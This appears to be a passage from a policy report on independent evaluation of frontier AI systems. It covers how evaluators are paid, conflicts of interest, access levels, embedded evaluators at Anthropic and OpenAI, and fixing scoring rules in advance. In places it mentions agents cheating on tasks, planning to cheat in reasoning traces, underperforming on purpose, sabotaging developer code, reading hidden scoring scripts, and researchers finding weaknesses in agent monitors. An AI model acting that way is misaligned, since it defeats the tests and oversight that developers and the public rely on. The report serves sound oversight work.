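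Gujarat's old rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The conflict of interest was also well known. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them had become mostly a formality.

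### What carries over to AI

AI developers choose their evaluators and often pay them, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. The evidence from audit firms that worked under both sets of rules probably applies best to AI, because it shows how professionals respond to their client and has little to do with pollution. The price of the old audits was also too low to cover every measurement, so auditors could not take them all. Similarly, even an honest evaluator has to leave out tests if it has too few days or tokens.

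Accuracy is harder to check in AI evaluations than in emissions audits. Two engineers using standard instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators with different harnesses may get different results, so a gap between them does not show that either one cheated. A second team can still re-score a sample of transcripts or re-run a fixed set of tasks with the same harness and budget, and a programme could reasonably tie part of the fee to agreement on those checks. It should not tie the fee to agreement on open-ended questions, such as whether a model is scheming, because evaluators would then have a reason to guess each other's answers.

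Random assignment works only if several auditors can do the same job. In the first year, 42 auditing firms worked at plants in the Gujarat sample. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI agents, and they specialise, so SecureBio's biologists could not easily replace Apollo Research's specialists in deception.

There is less reason to expect AI developers to fix reported problems as the plants did. The plants had to submit audits, and the regulator punished polluters: about a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment. In a private programme, a developer can decline the test and faces no such penalty for a bad result. An accurate report might still embarrass it or drive away customers, but the experiment did not test those pressures. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

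AI evaluators may also distort their findings differently from Gujarat's auditors, many of whom apparently invented readings. Repeating the measurements can expose invented readings. But if an AI evaluator avoids a sensitive question, repeating its published tests won't reveal the omission, because nothing it reported is false. The choice of evaluator is therefore at least as important as checks on its figures.

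### Five ways to pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. The table compares five ways to pay for an evaluation.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays a fee | Developer | Developer | Developer |
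| Evaluator refuses payment | Developer, by offering access | Donors, with credits from the developer | Developer or donors |
| Developer covers costs, with disclosure | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Voluntary industry fund | Fund | Developers jointly | Fund, or developers that stop contributing or refuse access |
| Mandatory fund with assigned evaluators | Fund | Developers, by law | Fund, under published rules |

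#### The developer pays a fee

The principled case for making the developer pay is that it creates the risk, profits from the product and knows most about the dangers, so the public should not have to pay to examine them. Developers can also find the money quickly. However, evaluators who depend on a client may behave like Gujarat's auditors. A programme can reduce this danger by agreeing a fixed fee before testing, with no part of it dependent on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations* also opposes paying evaluators more for finding more failures, which would give them a reason to exaggerate. An evaluator on a fixed fee still has a financial interest in winning the next contract.

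#### The evaluator refuses payment

METR does not accept money from AI companies or their executives. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a similar policy on cash, and MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes AVERI confirming that it took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. An evaluator that can pay its staff without the developer's help can refuse unacceptable terms.

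A developer can still influence an evaluator that refuses its money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. A developer also controls access and any free credits. An evaluator with enough donations could buy its own tokens. Otherwise, it could at least negotiate a fixed allowance that the developer may not reduce after seeing results.

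Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to fund the whole field. Donors may also have strong views on AI, so an evaluator that refuses developers' money should still name its largest donors.

#### The developer covers the costs

SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no funding for other assessments, and discloses in each public report which arrangement applied. Because it makes no profit on this work, SecureBio has less to gain from pleasing a client. But the costs include salaries, and an organisation that only breaks even may have little in reserve if the client leaves.

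Disclosing who paid for an evaluation is a weak remedy on its own. In Gujarat, everyone involved knew who paid the auditors, but the figures were still unusable. Readers of an AI evaluation can likewise guess the direction of a bias but not its size. If an evaluator consistently disclosed its funding and published enough paid and unpaid assessments, others could check whether paying clients get gentler conclusions about comparable models. Collecting enough cases would take years, and the comparison would be misleading if the evaluator charged mainly for low-risk models.

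#### Developers share a fund

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to contribute to a common fund that selects and pays evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their 2025 estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. No single developer could then use fees to reward or punish an evaluator.

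The developers might still share a preference for gentle tests, and any of them could stop contributing. A company can voluntarily give up some control over its funding, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, which also holds the board members' contracts. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that the board still relies on Meta for further funding. Paying evaluators several years in advance would protect them from sudden retaliation, but not from a company gradually losing interest.

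A fund also cannot force a developer to give assessors access. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want guaranteed access for assessors, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund could threaten to expel a company for breaking these rules, but that might not deter a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny.

#### A third body assigns the evaluator

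A mandatory fund would stop developers from withdrawing. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that companies pay fees set by law to an administrator that neither they nor the evaluators help govern. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans, and a committee would compare their competence, security and conflicts of interest before considering price. A company could object to an evaluator's documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but it could not choose a replacement.

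Regulators already use parts of this model. US law requires public companies and broker-dealers to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense.

Evaluators get too little notice before a release to allow for competitive bids and security vetting. The administrator could avoid the delay by approving evaluators in advance and assigning them to a developer for a year. A harder problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet, although California now requires private verifiers to be independent before they can be designated.

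A private programme could adopt part of this design without waiting for a law. The developer could vet several qualified evaluators for security before it has a model ready. A neutral body could then choose among them, at random if they are equally suitable. The developer would pay the fee into escrow before testing, and the neutral body would release it in stages as the evaluator finished collecting data, handed over its evidence and submitted its report. This would prevent the developer from rewarding a particular evaluator for a favourable report, although the developer could still refuse to take part next time.

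### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead its first embedded evaluation. Faculty would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic argued in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would help it evaluate the models. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

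Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It had already proposed such funding in a policy framework in June, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic therefore accepts much of the case against its interim arrangement of paying the evaluator directly.

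Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Anthropic's Claude models, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Accenture also promotes Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform it launched with Anthropic. An unfavourable report on Claude could make these services harder to sell.

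On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Tom's Guide attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. The signatories set three minimum conditions for an organisation doing this work:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
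- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

The letter does not rule out payment by the developer, so Anthropic's direct funding is compatible with it unless the amount depends on Faculty's findings. Anthropic does not own Accenture either. The second condition is harder to meet, because a dedicated practice and 30,000 trained staff are significant business on any ordinary reading. Keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the consultants would not change the interests of the company that employs both.

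Accenture's size and client base are a good argument for employing Faculty to improve Claude, but a weaker one for relying on Faculty to inform the public. Accenture can assign more people than a small nonprofit such as METR, and it does not depend on one evaluation contract for survival. It also has a reason to find faults early, because its own clients would suffer if Claude failed. However, it could protect those clients by reporting a fault privately to Anthropic.

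Faculty would face the same problem if it evaluated OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Selling both companies' models may make Accenture less loyal to either, but it also gives Accenture a stake in customers' confidence in AI generally.

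Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for safety. It did not give Accenture an exclusive role, and in September it was discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own funds. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Anthropic expects AI companies to work with several evaluators at once. Having several evaluators could help a great deal if one with no commercial ties can examine the same evidence as Faculty, but it would help much less if each covers a different subject, because nobody would then check the findings in which Accenture has an interest.

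Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. If it applies that rule to Faculty, Anthropic will have chosen the evaluator, paid it and approved its report. Readers would then have little reason to treat a favourable report as independent evidence, even if Faculty's technical work were excellent.

Urgency is a reasonable defence of direct payment for a first pilot, because an industry fund would have taken time to set up. Cost is a less convincing defence, because an investment of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggested for a single company. Anthropic could promise to move a stated share of its spending into a common fund by a stated date, so that outsiders could judge whether direct payment is temporary.

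### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Koivula and Tlaie propose that assessors who work with a single AI company be replaced after a set period, just as companies listed in the United Kingdom must replace their auditors. Rotation limits familiarity and brings in an evaluator with no earlier judgement to defend. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation is not enough. Its three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the next client was also free to choose a lenient auditor. Rotation is also controversial in financial auditing. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

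A new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, which could use up much of a short test. A programme might change the lead evaluator every two years and bring in a different organisation for every third or fourth evaluation. That would preserve some working knowledge while having new people regularly check old assumptions.

Developers' security concerns can conflict with evaluators' independence. Reuters reported that the parties were discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule covered whole organisations as well as individual staff, a small evaluator could lose all its other clients and depend on one developer for its income. A developer that requires exclusivity should guarantee the evaluator's income for the full term, even if the developer ends the work early.

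A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for one party and taking a role that affects the other. Before an evaluation, it should keep the developer's recent employees from judging work they contributed to. Former employees who still hold the developer's shares should not score results or write conclusions, however long ago they left. After the evaluation, a cooling-off period should prevent the developer from rewarding a favourable evaluator with a job. Twelve months is a reasonable starting point because several new models may appear in that time, making a direct trade of a favourable finding for a job less likely.

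These rules make hiring harder in a field that already struggles to hire. Former employees know where a developer's records are and which official explanations to doubt, so it would be wasteful to exclude them from every part of the work. They can help plan searches or build the environment while other people score the runs. The restriction on later jobs should fall mainly on the developer, which can promise not to recruit the team for a year. An evaluator who receives an offer anyway should disclose it and step aside at once, because the prospect of a job can influence her before she accepts it.

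### A disclosure statement

AEF-1 already asks evaluators to disclose payment and other potential conflicts. The disclosure is much more useful if it includes amounts, dates and names of roles. An explicit "none" is better than leaving an item out, which could mean that nobody asked. The statement below describes a fictional evaluation. A programme could substitute its own details and print the statement near the front of the report.

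> Developer A invited us to do this evaluation and approved each member of our team. It rejected one person we proposed, citing security. Developer A paid a fixed fee of $180,000 to cover our costs. It placed the full amount in escrow before testing began, and no part of it depended on our findings. It also gave us model credits worth $70,000 at list prices. Together, the fee and credits equal 20% of our income last year. We are discussing another evaluation with Developer A but have not agreed to one. We have no other business with Developer A. We do not sell or promote its products, and neither does any organisation that owns us or that we own. We have not discussed a sale of our organisation to any AI developer. Nobody who worked on this evaluation holds shares or options in an AI developer. Our lead engineer worked for Developer A until May 2024 and sold her shares in 2025. She built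 the test environment but did not score any runs. No member of the team has discussed a job with Developer A since the work began, and Developer A has agreed not to recruit any of them for 12 months after we publish this report. Our director, who is married to an employee of Developer A, took no part in the evaluation and did not approve this report. Our largest donor, which supplied 30% of our income last year, campaigns for slower AI development and did not see a draft. An evaluator with no financial ties to Developer A re-scored 60 runs chosen at random, and we list every disagreement in the appendix. We will publish a correction if we learn that any of this was wrong, and an update if any of it changes within 12 months.

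## Agreeing what the evaluator may see and use

An evaluator's access limits what it can conclude. If it can only send prompts to a finished product, it can show that an agent did something dangerous, but it has little basis for saying that the agent can't do such things. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asks readers not to regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it did not have the access an audit would need.

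### Which access supports which claim

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time. It sorts model access by depth.

With *black-box access*, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to show that an agent completed a particular attack under particular conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked the skill, refused, run into a safety filter or struggled with a poor harness. Testing a version without safety training, with the filters switched off, largely rules out refusals and filtering and gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. That test can't show how well the released product resists misuse, so an evaluator who wants to assess both needs both versions.

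Reasoning traces help evaluators distinguish inability from refusal or deliberate failure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. Raw traces are important because a summary could leave out the one sentence in which the model plans to cheat. Even raw traces support a claim about a model's motives only if the model writes down the reasoning it acts on.

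*Grey-box access* adds limited views of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but with log-probabilities she can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This method is less useful for agents, which can reach the same harmful result through many sequences of commands. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own data, which can bring out skills that ordinary prompts miss.

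*White-box access* lets an evaluator inspect and alter all of the model's internal activity. On models with public weights, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI may be changing that.

An evaluator needs documents to check what the developer claims about its own tests and safeguards, and some documents are much more useful than others. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator has to take a statement like this on trust, but with full internal reports and transcripts it could look for contradictions itself.

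Staff interviews matter more when the question is about a company's conduct, such as whether engineers follow a written safety rule, than in tests of dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy covers such tests and does not include interviews. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on non-public evidence, so that readers know which ones they can't check. Interviews also help an evaluator discover what to ask for. Employees "tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety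 research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

An evaluator with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because it has little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access can partly make up for the lack of time. Log-probabilities, for example, give steadier estimates from fewer samples. But extra documents help little if the evaluator has no time to read them, and they cannot reveal a hidden behaviour that only white-box methods can detect.

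### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. It describes three standards that could qualify: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
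|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, checkpoints, versions without safety training, reasoning traces, filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling and the filters' responses | AL2 plus all internals, custom training objectives and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions, topics in the training data, brief assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | AL1 plus non-public tool configurations and detailed methods of internal tests | AL2 plus full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data and the design of the agent's harness |
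| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The mapping is the researchers' reading of the Code and has no official status. They also warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply. AL1, the lowest level, is stricter about time than much actual practice. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and SecureBio had four business days for Astra, both less than AL1 requires. A report that claims "AL2 access" should therefore give the level for each part separately, or readers may assume that an evaluator with log-probabilities also had a month to use them.

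The levels also suit models better than agents. The design of the agent's harness is included only at AL3, although the same researchers note that it can greatly affect performance. An evaluator that wants to make claims about the agent that customers will use should ask for that agent's harness at any level.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. The main objection is security. An outsider can use log-probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Developers can reduce both risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire and recording what each evaluator opens. These precautions take staff time, but they seem worthwhile for a test that can find more than obvious faults.

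### Who decides when the parties disagree

An evaluator can contribute to a test without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing. There is no record of Kenya running the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects the paper examined, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence. Private evaluators of advanced models are often in this position, since they write the tests but the developer controls the model.

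*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* sets out a procedure for agreeing on the evaluator's access. The procedure is for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority licenses to assess AI systems. The evaluator first writes a plan that names the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed. The plan also states where, how and for how long the evaluator will have access. The evaluator records the plan before testing begins and justifies any later change.

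The body that licenses the evaluator then checks whether the requests are proportionate to the question and the risk. This is modeled on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers who want data from online platforms to show that they need it for their work. A company that objects must propose an alternative. If the two sides still disagree, an arbitration authority decides whether the company must comply or its alternative is good enough, and the decision is final and legally binding.

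The evaluator's report separates what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess because information was missing. "Insufficient evidence" counts as a valid result. This removes much of the incentive to withhold information, because a developer that refuses to share a damaging document gets this result instead of a pass.

A private programme has no licensing body, but it can write most of this into a contract. The two sides can name an arbitrator before testing and agree to be bound by her rulings. She needs clearance to see the disputed material, or she would have to take the developer's word for how sensitive it is. She also has to rule quickly, because in a four-day test a ruling that takes a week has the same effect as a refusal. The contract could require an answer within one working day and treat silence as a refusal that the evaluator may report.

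The table shows what the record might look like for a fictional evaluation of whether an agent would sabotage its developer's code during internal use.

| Evaluator's request and reason | Developer's answer | Outcome | Statement in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning traces, to distinguish inability from deliberate failure | Agreed | Full access | We read the traces of every run. |
| 5,000 random internal sessions, to find sabotage that the monitors missed | Refused because of customer data; offered the sessions with that data removed | Evaluator accepted | The removals affected 4% of sessions and did not change our conclusion. |
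| Private interviews with three engineers who run the monitors | Refused; offered written answers | Arbitrator ordered two interviews | We did not speak to the third engineer, who handles night-time alerts. |
| The model's architecture, to judge whether its reasoning traces are likely to be complete | Refused as a trade secret | Arbitrator upheld the refusal | We could not assess this question. |

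An arbitrator cannot physically force a developer to open its files. A developer might prefer to break the contract and pay damages, particularly if the files would embarrass it. The evaluator's final protection is therefore the right to publish that the developer refused and how this affected the conclusions. The contract has to include this right, because otherwise a confidentiality clause may cover the refusal too.

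### What the evaluator owes in return

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator may know a model's abilities and release date months before competitors do, and may be testing those competitors' models at the same time. METR said in February 2026 that it guards against leaks by assigning information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and labeling documents and chat channels with their level.

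The strictest rules cover unreleased models. METR gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to the developer as "playful-panda lab" even when both speakers know which company it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its outputs. They work in a private copy of METR's code that other staff can't open.

METR runs background checks on new staff and trains them one to one, with live mock questioning. Staff learn not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model. If they answered "no" whenever METR had no access and declined to comment otherwise, declining would reveal that METR had access. Forecasting on public prediction markets carries a similar risk. METR also logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

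METR's staff also accept limits on what they may say about developers. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official statements, METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task", because these might reveal what they have seen. The rule is sensible, but it prevents some of the best-informed people outside the laboratories from correcting misleading claims in public. METR's formal reports therefore have to include anything important that staff can't say informally.

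Need-to-know rules can also make an evaluation's results harder to check. If only the people who ran an evaluation can read its transcripts, nobody else at the evaluator can re-score them. An evaluator should name its second scorer and any outside reviewer before access begins, and ask the developer to clear them along with the rest of the team.

Attackers target even careful evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. Developers may reasonably cite such incidents when they insist that evaluators work on company premises.

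### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised soon afterwards that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems. The phrase is imprecise because what employees can see depends on their role, and a receptionist and a research director don't have the same access.

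Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for the work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that laboratories and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing. The evaluators' open letter, which had more than 200 signatories by October, asked for broad access and protection from retaliation.

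Negotiations then turned to preventing leaks, and Reuters reported in October that the measures under discussion included having laboratory employees observe embedded teams as they worked. An observer can stop someone from photographing a screen, but an engineer will be less candid with an evaluator while a colleague listens. An observer who sees which files the team opens can also warn managers where the investigation is heading. A log of the files each evaluator opened, which security staff check only if they suspect a leak, would protect most secrets with less effect on engineers' candour.

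The proposed bar on working at two laboratories at once has a stronger security rationale, because someone who has learned one company's methods still knows them while working at another. Applying the bar only to individuals with the deepest access would be enough. If it covered whole organisations, evaluators could no longer compare developers, as METR did in early 2026 when it assessed four companies in the same month.

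#### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Naming a comparison group makes the promise much easier to check. The METR employees still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

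METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. SecureBio started in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. This arrangement lets both sides build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable in its first review.

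Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. It compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's position, because bank inspectors are backed by a regulator and METR has only an agreement with Anthropic.

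#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's programme of 16 November gives each of its four assessors different access. Depending on the evaluation, this can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with researchers. Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will spend four months assessing four claims, as Mowshowitz relays:

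- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide material including training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that its monitors had flagged. Flagged behaviour can prove that a model attempted subversion, but not that it made no attempt, because the monitors may have missed some. To support the third claim, Apollo will need a sample of unflagged activity.

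OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or for security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

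The confirmation rule has a sound purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. The approved list is harder to defend. An engineer who thinks a safety test is badly flawed may not be on it, and she would have to tell the company she wanted to talk.

Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's scope covers a single training run and is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

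Narrow access can produce useful findings if the question is equally narrow. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. They did not need to read everyone's messages for this. Broader access matters when evaluators don't know in advance where the evidence is. During the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had held them to their original two days, they would have written their report without those transcripts.

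### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings, and part of the dispute is about how a developer's staff may talk to evaluators.

OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni said investigators identified the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, who had helped METR analyse the attack. Security officers examined the OpenAI researchers' phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved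 Signal for such use, but that this was not its only reason.

OpenAI says that the three researchers broke "clear policies" on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

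All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

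Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have a stake in how people see their conduct. OpenAI's objection to the disappearing messages is fair, since they leave no record of what anyone shared, though such a record might also have cleared the researchers. The researchers also have a fair complaint about the lack of written reasons, without which other employees can't learn from the case which conversations are safe. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak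 and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties. If he is right, evaluators could lose candid sources at OpenAI even if every dismissal was justified.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has since allowed its staff to share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, while OpenAI has required its staff to get approval before a substantive conversation with Apollo. Anthropic's rule is better for finding unexpected problems, provided the listed categories are precise enough for a nervous engineer to apply.

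Staff also need a channel that keeps a record their managers can't casually read. A neutral party could hold the messages and open them only if someone alleges a leak. The contract could name a person to rule on doubtful cases within a day. It could also require the outside arbitrator to review the evidence before the developer disciplines anyone for speaking to an evaluator. After that review, the developer could still dismiss an employee who gave away secrets.

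## Fixing the tests and the scoring rules before the runs

An evaluator with excellent access can still publish a misleading score, because a score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Suppose an agent attempts 100 programming tasks, solves 40, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success. If the evaluator drops the runs with cheating, the score is 50%, since the agent solved 40 of the remaining 80. Whoever picks the tasks could replace 20 of the failed ones with tasks the agent has practised. Whoever builds the harness could let the agent keep its notes between steps, which might turn another ten failures into successes.

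Each of these choices can be reasonable, but someone who makes them after seeing the scores can pick the result she prefers, perhaps without noticing. The evaluator should therefore make as many of them as possible before the runs and record any later changes.

### A dated plan

The plan in which the evaluator requests access should also fix how the evaluator will test and score the agent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to define a test's purpose and exactly what it measures before running it. They then write a protocol that covers the test items, the prompts, and how they will query the model and score its answers. The guidance leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, but many of its practices also apply to agents. A plan for testing an agent should also specify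 the harness.

The evaluator can prove the plan's date by giving a copy to the reviewer. If the plan is confidential, she can publish its hash, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later receives the plan can recompute the hash, which won't match if someone has changed even a comma.

An evaluator can't fix every detail in advance, because to find the most an agent can do, she has to improve the prompts and tools as she learns how the model behaves. Under the network's guidance, she may do this, but she should use the same scoring criteria for every model and record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. She can avoid tuning the harness to particular tasks by experimenting on a practice set, then freezing the harness before she runs the real test set.

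### Holdout sets and hidden solutions

SecureBio's practice of comparing a holdout set with shared tasks works best if the two sets are equally hard. Assigning tasks to them at random is the simplest way to achieve this. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, has public and private tasks that differ in difficulty. To allow for this, it verifies an outside team's score only if the results on the two sets are within 3 percentage points of each other on its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, or within 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Because it publishes these limits, it can't easily adjust them to suit a particular team.

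Comparing scores on the shared problems with scores on a small holdout set reveals only large discrepancies. If a model can solve a quarter of all problems of a certain kind, its score on 50 of them will usually fall between about 13% and 37%. A developer could therefore gain several points from having seen the shared problems without the comparison revealing it.

ARC Prize calls its main test set "semi-private" because the tasks pass through developers' servers. It requires developers not to retain the tasks and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Solutions are easier to protect because they never have to leave the evaluator. A developer with only the questions could hire experts to answer them, but that takes time and money. SecureBio plants canary strings (unique sequences of characters) in its tests and checks whether any tasks have leaked to the public.

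The evaluator has to hide the solutions from the agent as well. An agent that can search its own computer may find the scoring script or the expected answer there, so both should be on a machine it can't reach.

### A rule for excluding runs

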